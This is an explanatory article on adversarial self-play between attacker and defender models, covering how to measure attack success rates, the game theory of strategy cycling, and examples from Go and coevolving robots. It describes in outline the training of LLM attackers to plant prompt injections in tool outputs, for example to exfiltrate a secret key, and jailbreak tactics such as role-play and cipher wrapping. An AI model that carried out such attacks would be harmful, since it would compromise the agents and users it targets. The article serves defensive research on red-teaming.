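# How attacker and defender strategies change together in self-play, and how to measure the changes

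## What is adversarial self-play, and why is a score curve not enough?

Adversarial self-play trains a machine-learning system by having it compete against copies of itself, or against other systems training at the same time, so its opponents get harder to beat as it improves. The method produced programs that play Go and chess above human level. Developers of language models now use it for security. An attacker model earns reward for causing a defined failure, and a defender model earns reward for preventing it. The failure may be a harmful answer, or an AI agent obeying instructions that a stranger planted in a web page.

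*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Work on language models uses the term more broadly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an OpenAI attacker model that trains alongside a group of separate defender models. Under either definition, each side's learning changes the other side's problem. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that new attacks change which defences still work. Defensive updates also change which attacks succeed. Because both sides keep changing, the share of attacks that succeed, which is the number developers watch most closely, is hard to interpret.

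### How two learners train against each other

A policy is the rule by which a player chooses its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and for a language model the actions are the text it writes. A rollout is one complete episode of play, and the reward is a number that scores the result. An update is a small change to the network that makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy that the developers save from time to time so that they can reload it later.

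GPT-Red's training shows the cycle. Each iteration starts with a task for the defender: a conversation, a set of files and one defender model from the group. The algorithm picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, typically the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to a web address. The attacker drafts an attack, tries versions of it on the defender and submits a final one. If the attack breaks the rules, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise the algorithm inserts the attack, lets the defender continue, computes both rewards and updates both models.

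How hard an update pushes depends on how a group of attempts compares. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, has the attacker write 16 attacks for the same harmful request, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and gives each attack an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update makes the text of the successful attacks more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives the attacker no learning signal. Even within one group, then, an attack's advantage depends on how the other attacks did and on the current defender, not on an outside standard.

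The two sides can learn at once or take turns. Wallace and colleagues update attacker and defender together at the end of each iteration. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) freeze the defender for a set number of steps while the attacker trains, then freeze the attacker while the defender trains. Tava gives the attacker two updates for every one of the defender's. Alternating lets each side train for a while against a fixed opponent, whereas simultaneous updates change the opponent at every step.

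### One policy for both sides, or two roles

In Go, both players follow the same rules and have the same goal. Zhang and colleagues call a game symmetric when all players have the same strategies available and the payoffs do not depend on which player takes which side. One policy can then play both sides. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the designer only has to rearrange the input to show the position from the side the network is playing. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through this kind of self-play.

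A policy that plays an exact copy of itself in a symmetric game, taking each side equally often, scores 50% on average. This score is the same on the first day of training and the last, so it doesn't measure skill.

Attackers and defenders have different moves and different goals. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a few unimportant files, while the defender has a whole task to finish. The attacker's success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it rises and falls over training like an ordinary learning curve. Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system that Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss, trains a single model to attack and defend, but the two roles still have different moves and goals.

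### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker succeeds. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the attacker receives the ASR and the defender receives 1 − ASR, their payoffs add up to one. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best choice. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines a two-player zero-sum game as a table of numbers between 0 and 1, and a table of ASRs has that form.

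A tactic is a recognisable kind of attack. In an invented example, the attacker has two tactics, wrapping a harmful request in role-play or writing it in a cipher. The defender can run only one of two filters at a time.

| ASR | Defender filters role-play | Defender filters ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses role-play | 20% | 60% |
| Attacker uses a cipher | 60% | 20% |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to the role-play filter is the cipher, which has an ASR of 60%. The defender's best response to the cipher is to change filters, which cuts the ASR to 20%. The attacker's best response is then to go back to role-play. In every cell of the table, one side can do better by switching.

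A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A strategy here means a player's whole way of playing, including the mix of tactics it uses. Write A and D for the equilibrium strategies of attacker and defender, and a and d for any alternatives. The condition is then

ASR(a, D) ≤ ASR(A, D) ≤ ASR(A, d)

To find A, let the attacker use role-play with probability p. The ASR is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) against the role-play filter and 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) against the cipher filter. The two are equal at p = 0.5, where both are 0.4. The same calculation for the defender gives an even split between the filters. The ASR at equilibrium is therefore 40%. The attacker can guarantee at least 40% against any defender in the table, and the defender can keep any attacker to at most 40%.

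A strategy shift is a lasting change in a player's mix of tactics or in how it carries them out, as distinct from random variation between samples. An attacker that moved from an even split to 90% ciphers and stayed there would have shifted its strategy.

Real training is not strictly zero-sum. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the two models opposed rewards on harmful requests, but a defender with no other reward could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so they also include harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. In GPT-Red's training, the defender has to complete its original task as well as resist the attack. If an attack stops the defender from completing the task but doesn't reach the attacker's goal, neither side gets its reward, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

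The percentage also needs a definition each time it appears. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe ASR as the fraction of attacks that a judge rates successful, but find that its exact meaning differs between studies and even within them. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the objectives on which the target model gives a harmful response. Wallace and colleagues, in a test of repeated attempts, count the cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. The choice of definition can hide differences between attackers. Tava tested attackers from three training set-ups with eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests. The attackers succeeded in 84%, 67% and 53% of individual attacks, but all three scored 100% when measured by the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched measures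 to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

### What a flat curve can mean

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition of ASR, and the current attacker's ASR against the current defender stays at 40% for a whole training run. In the invented game, very different training histories could produce that same flat curve.

Three different runs could produce the same flat plot at 40% ASR. In the first, neither side has learned anything, and both choose at random, so the ASR stays where it started. In the second, both have learned at the same pace, with the attacker finding tactics that are not in the table and the defender finding filters for them. The final attacker might then break the original defender 90% of the time, while the original attacker would rarely succeed against the final defender. In the third, the attacker switches to ciphers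 and scores 60%, the defender changes filters and the ASR drops to 20%, then the attacker returns to role-play and the pattern repeats. This is called cycling, where players return to earlier strategies because each strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. A plot that averages over enough steps turns these swings into a level 40%. The defender is safer than at the start only in the run where both sides learned.

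In the Red Queen effect, both sides may change quickly while the score between them stays the same. The American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen found in the fossil record that a group's chance of extinction hardly depended on how long it had existed. His explanation, which Solé (2022) retells in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, was that other species make up much of any species' surroundings, so when one improves, the others are worse off until they respond. He named this after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, in whose country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* traces similar contests in computing to Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in the 1980s. It also mentions W. Daniel Hillis, who in 1992 evolved sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put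 numbers in order, against test cases that evolved to defeat them. During the 1990s, researchers who evolved competing programs and robots found that they could not distinguish progress from drift or repetition in their fitness plots, and they adopted the biologists' term. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) extends the idea to language models, which write programs that fight one another in Core War, a game that takes place inside a simulated computer's memory.

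Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, study a population of prompts for one language model. The prompts negotiate with each other over three items, and each prompt's fitness is its average score against rivals from the current population. That fitness ranks the prompts within a generation, but it "cannot certify progress", because the prompts face only each other and their scores need not rise even if they all improve. The paper therefore adds a panel of opponents that is fixed at the start and exempt from selection, so that scores from different generations can be compared.

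The population's average score against a fixed panel can rise because selection removes the weaker starting prompts, even if the remaining prompts contain nothing new. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as training only if its final average beats the score of the best single prompt in the first generation.

Tava's experiment shows how much testing against a fixed opponent can add to training curves. One attacker trained against a defender that was also learning, and another trained against a defender frozen in its original state. Over the last four of 24 iterations, their training curves overlapped, with success rates of 57–65% and 51–67%. Judged by those curves alone, the attackers seem about equally good. Against the same untrained defender, however, the first succeeded in 84% of its attacks and the second in 67%. The second attacker had trained against that defender, so its two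 measurements nearly agree. The first attacker's training curve probably understated its gains because its opponent was learning too. There was only one run of each kind, and the two had begun to diverge before the first defender update. Chance may therefore account for much of the gap's size, but the training curves did not show the gap at all.

### What a falling curve can mean

A falling ASR is easier to misread because it is what the defender's developers hope to see. If it drops from 50% to 30%, the defender may have learned to resist attacks. But the attacker may have become worse, either by drifting into attacks that break the rules and receive no reward or by abandoning a tactic that still worked. The ASR will also fall if the defender begins to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, which makes it less useful. Tava checked for this with 56 benign prompts and found that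 the updated defenders refused at most one more of them than the original did.

Wallace and colleagues plot the attacker's training ASR over a long run and find a series of dips. They match the dips to moments when the defender had patched one strategy and the attacker had not yet moved on to the next, and they call these dynamics healthy. They also examine the attacks themselves, and their interpretation is plausible. But the curve would show the same kind of dip if the attacker had dropped a working tactic for one it had not yet mastered. Distinguishing the two cases requires results against fixed opponents, such as those in a cross-play matrix, which tabulates the results of saved attackers against saved defenders.

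## Why do strategies keep shifting instead of settling?

The invented game with two tactics had an equilibrium at 40%, but two players who always chose the best reply to each other's last move would never have reached it. Adding a third tactic makes the reason easier to see and helps separate two kinds of endless change that look the same on a plot.

### Three tactics and one guard

Suppose the attacker can wrap a harmful request in role-play, write it in a cipher or split it across several messages. The defender can guard against only one of these tactics at a time. A tactic's attack success rate (ASR) is 10% if the defender guards against it and 70% otherwise.

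Best responses cycle here, as they did with two tactics. The attacker moves from role-play to ciphers to split requests, and the guard adapts to each in turn, so the ASR alternates between 70% and 10%. Once the guard has adapted to split requests, role-play works again and the cycle repeats.

At equilibrium, both players mix their strategies. If the attacker uses each tactic a third of the time, the ASR is (10 + 70 + 70)/3 = 50% whichever tactic the defender guards against. If the defender spreads its guard evenly, every tactic also has an ASR of 50%. The plotted score of the endless chase averages only 40%, because a defender that keeps reacting guards against the right tactic half the time instead of a third. The score is 10% during that half and 70% during the other.

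Under cumulative patching, the defender starts with no patches and keeps every one it adds. The attacker uses role-play until the defender patches it, then switches to the cipher, and then to splitting. After all three are patched, every tactic succeeds 10% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing from a third switch, back to role-play, and the shifting stops.

This chase ends only because the attacker runs out of tactics. If the attacker invents a fourth, such as hiding the request in a table of data, the ASR returns to 70% until the defender patches that one too. If the attacker keeps inventing tactics, the ASR keeps moving between 70% and 10%, as it does in the chase with one guard.

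| | ASR over time | ASR of role-play after two further patches |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling: one guard, three tactics | 70%, 10%, 70%, 10%, without end | 70% |
| Cumulative patching: three tactics | 70% and 10% in turn, then 10% for good | 10% |
| Cumulative patching with invention | 70%, 10%, 70%, 10%, without end | 10% |

Cycling and invention differ only in how well an old attack works against the new defender. A real defender may fall anywhere between the two, because a neural network has no fixed number of guards and a new patch can weaken an old patch without removing it.

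### Why small updates circle the equilibrium

Best responses jump from one extreme to another. Training makes small updates instead, but in general these don't converge to the even mix either. The game of matching pennies shows why.

Each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, the defender wins a point from the attacker, and if they differ, the attacker wins a point from the defender. The attacker's heads and tails can stand for two tactics, and the defender's for the guards against them. Let x be the probability that the attacker plays heads and y the probability that the defender does. At equilibrium, both are ½. Let u = x − ½ and v = y − ½ be the deviations from equilibrium. On average, the attacker earns (1 − y) − y = −2v by playing heads and 2v by playing tails, while the defender earns 2u by playing heads and −2u by playing tails.

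A gradient learner raises the probability of each option at the rate by which its payoff exceeds the average of the options:

du/dt = −2v

dv/dt = 2u

The squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², then changes at the rate 2u(−2v) + 2v(2u) = 0, so the pair circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If the attacker plays heads too often, the defender drifts towards heads, which makes tails more profitable for the attacker, and the attacker starts to move back. When the attacker reaches an even mix, the defender is furthest from one, so the attacker keeps moving towards tails.

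Replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, makes each option grow in proportion to its current share as well as its advantage. It is also the continuous form of multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm. Here it gives

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

This time the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. It equals 1/16 at equilibrium and less everywhere else, so a pair of strategies that starts away from equilibrium never reaches it. If the attacker starts at 80% heads and the defender at 50%, the product is 0.04. Later the defender is at 80% and the attacker at 50%, then the attacker falls to 20% while the defender is at 50%, then the defender falls to 20% while the attacker is at 50%, and the cycle repeats.

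*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this happens for a whole family of learners. Each learner adds up what every option would have earned so far, then plays the mix that maximises the total minus a penalty for uneven mixes. Different penalties give the two sets of equations above. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the options' running totals. A set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of those differences, and a conserved quantity keeps it within a bounded region, so it must eventually overlap its old position.

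Play keeps returning to earlier strategies even if the two players use different penalties or one player's rewards are rescaled, though rescaling changes the path. Doubling the defender's reward for a blocked attack therefore doesn't stop the cycling. The attacker permanently drops any tactics that belong to no equilibrium, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play keeps cycling among the rest. It settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one tactic in it.

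All of this assumes continuous time, but training moves in steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) compares simultaneous and alternating updates. When both players update at once, each step follows the tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 2% a step and doubles in about 35 steps, until one player reaches 0% or 100% heads. When the players take turns, and each sees the other's latest update, the errors cancel and their strategies stay on a slightly squashed circle.

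Sampling pushes strategies further from equilibrium. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), learners updated on the moves they actually drew, not on exact probabilities. Their strategies drifted towards the corners, where each player uses one option almost all the time. Language-model training also learns from samples, though its algorithms differ. Runs can also be hard to repeat exactly. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) follows a small block of neighbouring starting points in matching pennies under multiplicative weights, and the block stretches into a long thin band as it circles. Two runs that begin almost identically can therefore be at quite different points of the loop later on, so a tiny difference in starting point can be enough to explain a difference in timing.

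### Average play can converge while current play does not

Neither player stays at equilibrium for more than a moment, but each player's average strategy converges to it. In the replicator equations, ln(y/(1 − y)) changes at the rate 2(2x − 1). Over one complete loop y returns to its starting value, so the total change is zero and x must average exactly ½, its equilibrium value. The same argument works for y.

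The general argument uses regret, which is the amount per round by which the best single option in hindsight would have beaten what the player earned. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time a player's regret is at most a constant divided by the length of play, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, the two players' regrets add up to the duality gap of their average strategies, which is the total they could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's average strategy. The gap therefore shrinks as the regrets shrink.

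When players learn by gradient steps, their average strategies have a faster known rate of convergence if the players update in turns rather than simultaneously. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, proved that with alternating updates and a small enough fixed step, the gap of the average strategies falls in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, in every finite zero-sum game and from every starting point. The known rate for simultaneous updates is 1/√T. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many rounds with alternating updates and a hundred times as many with simultaneous ones. However, the latest pair of strategies may not converge even when the average does. Nan and colleagues give a game with two options per player in which the gap of the latest pair never approaches zero, whatever the step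 size.

Developers usually release the last checkpoint, which in the three-tactic game is a defender that guards against only one tactic. An attacker that knows which tactic is guarded can use another and succeed 70% of the time. The average defender over the same run would have held any attacker to 50%. To deploy that average, developers would have to keep many checkpoints and draw one at random for each conversation. Averaging the networks' weights would not produce the same behaviour, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to weights.

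### What optimistic and regularised updates change

An optimistic learner treats the opponent's latest change as a forecast of the next one. In matching pennies the attacker's update with step size η becomes

u(t+1) = u(t) − 2η[2v(t) − v(t−1)]

and the defender's changes in the same way. The correction turns each step inward, so that it cuts across the circle like a chord. With the step size of 0.1 that made plain simultaneous play double its distance in 35 steps, the optimistic pair halves its distance about every 33. The survey of results in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists optimistic gradient and the related extra-gradient method among those whose current play converges in zero-sum games, where the plain versions fail.

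Regularised updates pull each player towards a reference policy. If the reference is an even mix and the pull has strength τ, the equations become

du/dt = −2v − τu

dv/dt = 2u − τv

and the squared distance shrinks at the rate 2τ(u² + v²). The circle becomes an inward spiral. The price is that play settles on the equilibrium of a slightly different game. If the attacker's reference plays heads 80% of the time, the defender's stays even and τ is 0.5, the pair comes to rest with the attacker at 52% heads and the defender at 57%. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves the general version for games with hidden information, and also shows how to recover the original equilibrium when it uses every option.

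Regularisation has worked beyond small tabular games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) includes training logs for Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego. Its training steps were large and heavily regularised early on, and small and lightly regularised by the end. That order makes sense because a strong pull towards the reference policy stops the early swings, and a weak pull later leaves little bias. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's own past weights as the reference, and its learners converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where agents must navigate a grid to carry out each choice. A reference made from past play favours moves that were once useful, whereas an even mix of all moves pulls the policy just as hard towards useless ones.

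But settling doesn't make the defender secure. A perfectly damped version of the three-tactic game settles at an ASR of 50%, and only more guards can lower that. A new tactic would also change the game, and both sides would start changing their strategies again.

### Learning speed, turns and memory

If the attacker learns at rate α and the defender at rate β, the conserved quantity in continuous matching pennies becomes u²/α + v²/β. One loop takes π/√(αβ), so both sides shift more often when either learns faster. If the attacker learns four times as fast as the defender, its swings are twice as wide as the defender's.

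If updates can't push a probability below 0 or above 1, an attacker that learns much faster than the defender soon swings between all heads and all tails. Before the defender can move far in one direction, the attacker has already gone to the other extreme and pushed it back. The defender therefore stays within ½√(β/α) of the even mix, which is between 45% and 55% heads when the attacker is 100 times faster. In a log of such a run, the attacker's tactics would change constantly, while the defender, which is close to equilibrium, would hardly change.

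*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) tests the idea on rock-paper-scissors with five training schedules. In four of them, both players take gradient steps or both play full best responses, either simultaneously or in turn, and the defender ends up easy to exploit. In the fifth, the attacker plays a full best response while the defender takes one small step, and the defender's exploitability falls almost to zero. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence for a wider class of games in which play passes through many states, provided one player's steps are much smaller than the other's. A modest difference may not be enough. Tava's schedule gave the attacker two updates for each of the defender's, and at that ratio, under the formula for pennies, the defender would still swing by 35 points either way. A language model is a far more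 complicated learner, so the formula may not carry over.

Turn-taking affects the timing more directly. When one side trains for a long stretch against a frozen opponent, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' schedule, it can come close to a best response before the opponent trains. Strategy shifts then cluster just after each handover, so their timing reflects the developers' schedule. The score also depends on when in the schedule it is measured. In the three-tactic game, it is 70% at the end of each attacker phase and 10% at the end of each defender phase.

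How long a learner remembers old payoffs affects how quickly its strategy settles. A learner that sums all its past payoffs is slow to switch options. If heads has beaten tails by half a point a round for 100 rounds, tails needs another 100 rounds at the same margin to catch up, and the opponent keeps changing strategy in the meantime. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) built a family of games with two options per player in which this delay makes even optimistic learners overshoot the equilibrium. In these games, one player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the same option almost every time, and a small number δ sets how far the strategy is from always choosing it. Learners with long memories go far past the equilibrium and return in slowly shrinking loops. They are still far from equilibrium after about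 1/δ rounds, a number that grows without limit as δ shrinks. Optimistic gradient descent gives old payoffs less weight when choosing its next move and spirals in quickly.

Remembering old attacks, by contrast, can help the defender. If the defender in the three-tactic game has two guards and always covers the last two tactics it met, the equilibrium ASR falls from 50% to 30%. The strategies still keep shifting, because the defender has to drop its oldest guard to cover the third tactic, and the attacker then returns to the tactic left unguarded. The second guard only makes the attacker wait longer before an old tactic works again. With three guards, the shifting stops. A learner may therefore do best to forget old payoffs quickly but remember every old attack, which is one reason developers train against archives of past opponents.

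### Skill, match-ups and the spinning top

In the games so far, changing tactics only shifts who has the advantage, but training can also make a player better overall. An advantage is transitive when it carries over from one opponent to the next, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It is cyclic when it depends on the match-up, as in rock-paper-scissors. An attacker that learns to write more convincing text, and gains ten points with every tactic, has gained transitive skill. An attacker that switches from role-play to ciphers has gained a cyclic advantage, because it does better only against defenders that don't guard against ciphers.

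Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, use a simple model with both parts, in which the result of player i against player j is

(skill of i − skill of j) + match-up term

and the match-up term changes sign when the players swap places. If differences in skill are much larger than the match-up terms, self-play climbs. If they are small, it can go round in circles.

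"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proposes that in games people enjoy, the balance between skill and cycling depends on the level of play. If strategies are stacked by skill, with the width at each height showing how much cycling there is among them, the stack is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again towards the top, where skill decides most games. If this is right, endless shifting occurs mostly at middling levels of play.

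Part of the argument is a theorem about how long cycles can get. If each player can send n bits through its moves before the game is decided, one can design 2ⁿ numbered strategies. Each strategy signals its number, reads its opponent's, and then plays to the result a table assigns to that pair. The table can hold any pattern of wins, including a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, a player can signal about 1,000 bits by the order in which it fills its own half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't establish the shape.

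Czarnecki and colleagues made about 1,000 players per game by running search programs at many depths and with many random seeds, including some that tried to lose, and played them all against each other. They then computed the equilibrium of the full table of results, removed the strategies it used as the top cluster, and repeated the procedure on the rest. A large cluster means a lot of cycling at that skill level. The clusters were largest at middling skill in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small-board versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor. The same was true in StarCraft II, but those players came from one training system, AlphaStar, in which new agents had trained to beat the old ones. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this would make the earliest agents look like deliberate losers.

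They also trained populations of different sizes on these tables, each time replacing the oldest member with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, while almost all populations above a critical size reached the best one. As in the three-guard result, but on a larger scale, progress became reliable once the population was big enough to cover the styles that counter one another.

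Human games fit the hypothesis fairly well. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed over a billion online chess records and found that cycling peaked at middle ratings, between 1300 and 1700, and faded towards the top. Most players are also in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold players back there, although the overlap alone can't establish that. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Some AI results also fit the hypothesis. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) led the public ranking of an online strategy game for two months and beat the strongest humans, and its developers didn't need a population of opponents to train it.

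The evidence hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from top-level Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet they lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. In a payoff table with only these three players, the equilibrium would mix all of them, so the amateur would belong to the top cluster along with KataGo. The experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues were unlikely to find such a cycle, because none of their search programs had trained to exploit one particular opponent. The hypothesis may still hold if the top becomes narrow only closer to perfect play than KataGo has reached. But KataGo already plays far better than any human, so even then the hypothesis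 would give little reason to expect existing systems to avoid such cycles.

Attack and defence also may not belong to this class of games at all. Czarnecki and colleagues explain the shape partly by which games people enjoy playing, but security contests aren't chosen for enjoyment. Their method also assumes symmetric games, so each player would have to be an attacker and a defender combined. One game that did not fit was Blotto, in which each side divides a fixed number of units among several fields. Its clusters keep growing as play gets stronger. Spreading limited guards over many possible attacks seems closer to Blotto than to Go.

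The Go attacks also resemble invention more than cycling. Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. They added a rule against such passes and trained a new attacker. It lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and won all 1,048 test games against the patched program playing without search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three further defences. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the reliable attacks were new variants of the ring trick. A single tactic may therefore contain many versions that need separate patches, and a defender can keep every patch it has learned and still face new attacks.

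## Which shifts have been seen in games and simulated robots?

Cycling and invention can produce the same score curve, but researchers have found clear cases of both by watching the players. One of the clearest cases of cycling comes from two small wheeled robots.

### Predators and prey that kept changing back

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved neural networks to drive a predator and its prey around a walled arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a narrow view. The prey could drive twice as fast, but it had only infrared sensors that reached three or four centimetres, with blind spots at the rear left and rear right. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 movement steps. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0.

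The networks learned by selection, without gradient updates. Each side had a population of 100 networks. In every generation, each network faced the best opponents of the ten previous generations, and the top 20 networks each produced five randomly mutated copies. Nolfi and Floreano made ten simulated runs of 100 generations. The same set-up had shown similar dynamics on real robots, although noise eliminated some fragile strategies.

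Two predator strategies and two prey strategies kept reappearing. Predators either chased the prey or stayed roughly in place and struck when it came within reach. Prey either sat still near a wall until they sensed a predator or drove fast around the arena. Chasing usually beats sitting still, because the prey often notice the predator too late, so the prey switch to driving fast. This beats chasing because the prey are quicker, so the predators switch to ambush, which works because fast-moving prey eventually come close by themselves. The prey then return to sitting still, which beats ambush because neither robot approaches the other, and the predators return to chasing, which completes the cycle after four changes.

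In the best run, the prey took up fast driving at generation 21, dropped it at about generation 36, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. The predators adopted ambush at generation 10, switched to chasing at about generation 38, and went back to ambush at generation 57. Nolfi and Floreano report that the prey generally switched first and forced the predators to follow. This fits the first part of the run, where the prey gave up fast driving about two generations before the predators gave up ambush. But the predators then returned to ambush one generation before the prey returned to fast driving. Gaps this short in a single run are weak evidence about which side led.

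Nolfi and Floreano recognised the strategies by watching the best robots of successive generations. They also plotted each robot's average speed against its average distance from its opponents. The prey formed two separate clusters, each containing robots from early and late generations. The predators were spread along a continuum between chasing and ambush, so these two labels simplify their behaviour. Nolfi and Floreano also ran a master tournament, which tests the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. The results showed no overall improvement when averaged over the ten runs.

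Some prey nearly broke the cycle by circling while they waited and speeding away once they sensed a predator. This strategy could in principle defeat both chasing and ambush, but it failed when the predator approached through a blind spot. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and kept the same selection procedure, both sides improved over the generations. This supports their explanation that prey with poor senses did better by switching strategies because they could not refine any one strategy very far.

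Drawing opponents from all earlier generations also made the strategies more stable, even when the prey had no camera. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, but they lasted longer and improved. But when the prey had cameras, robots evolved against opponents from all earlier generations tended to do worse than those evolved against recent opponents, although results varied widely between runs.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) extended the contest to 150,000 generations with newer simulated robots. A plain algorithm still produced no lasting progress. Another algorithm evolved ten robots at a time against ten opponents, then ranked them against all 80 opponents and discarded those that had improved only against the ten. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards quick captures, its final predators scored about 0.25 against prey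 of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

The robots' behaviour also became more intricate. Simione and Nolfi measured how much a robot's speed and turning changed from one step to the next. This measure rose until about generation 90,000 with the second algorithm, but did not change significantly with the plain algorithm. In late generations, prey alternated between driving forwards and backwards, and predators reversed suddenly to block an escape. Whether old strategies return therefore depends on both the game and how training selects the survivors.

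### Hide-and-seek: shelters, ramps and surfing

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the standard example of escalation, in which each side adds new tactics instead of going back to old ones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed two teams of one to three simulated agents in an arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

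Each game, or episode, lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, the hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area lost 10 points. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp. One network controlled every agent on both teams, but each agent acted only on its own observations and memory.

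Six phases followed. Baker and colleagues give approximate episode counts for the start of most of them.

| Phase | Who changed | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Shelters | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
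| Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box and ramp before the seekers can move | Later, no count given |

The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to counter the ramps, perhaps because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes. The seekers then took about 270 million more to discover surfing. A surfing seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so the seeker could slide across the arena with the box. Elsewhere Baker and colleagues put the arrival of ramp defence at 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, so the counts are only a rough guide to timing.

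The reward did not show every phase. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents had locked, during the preparation period and over the whole game.

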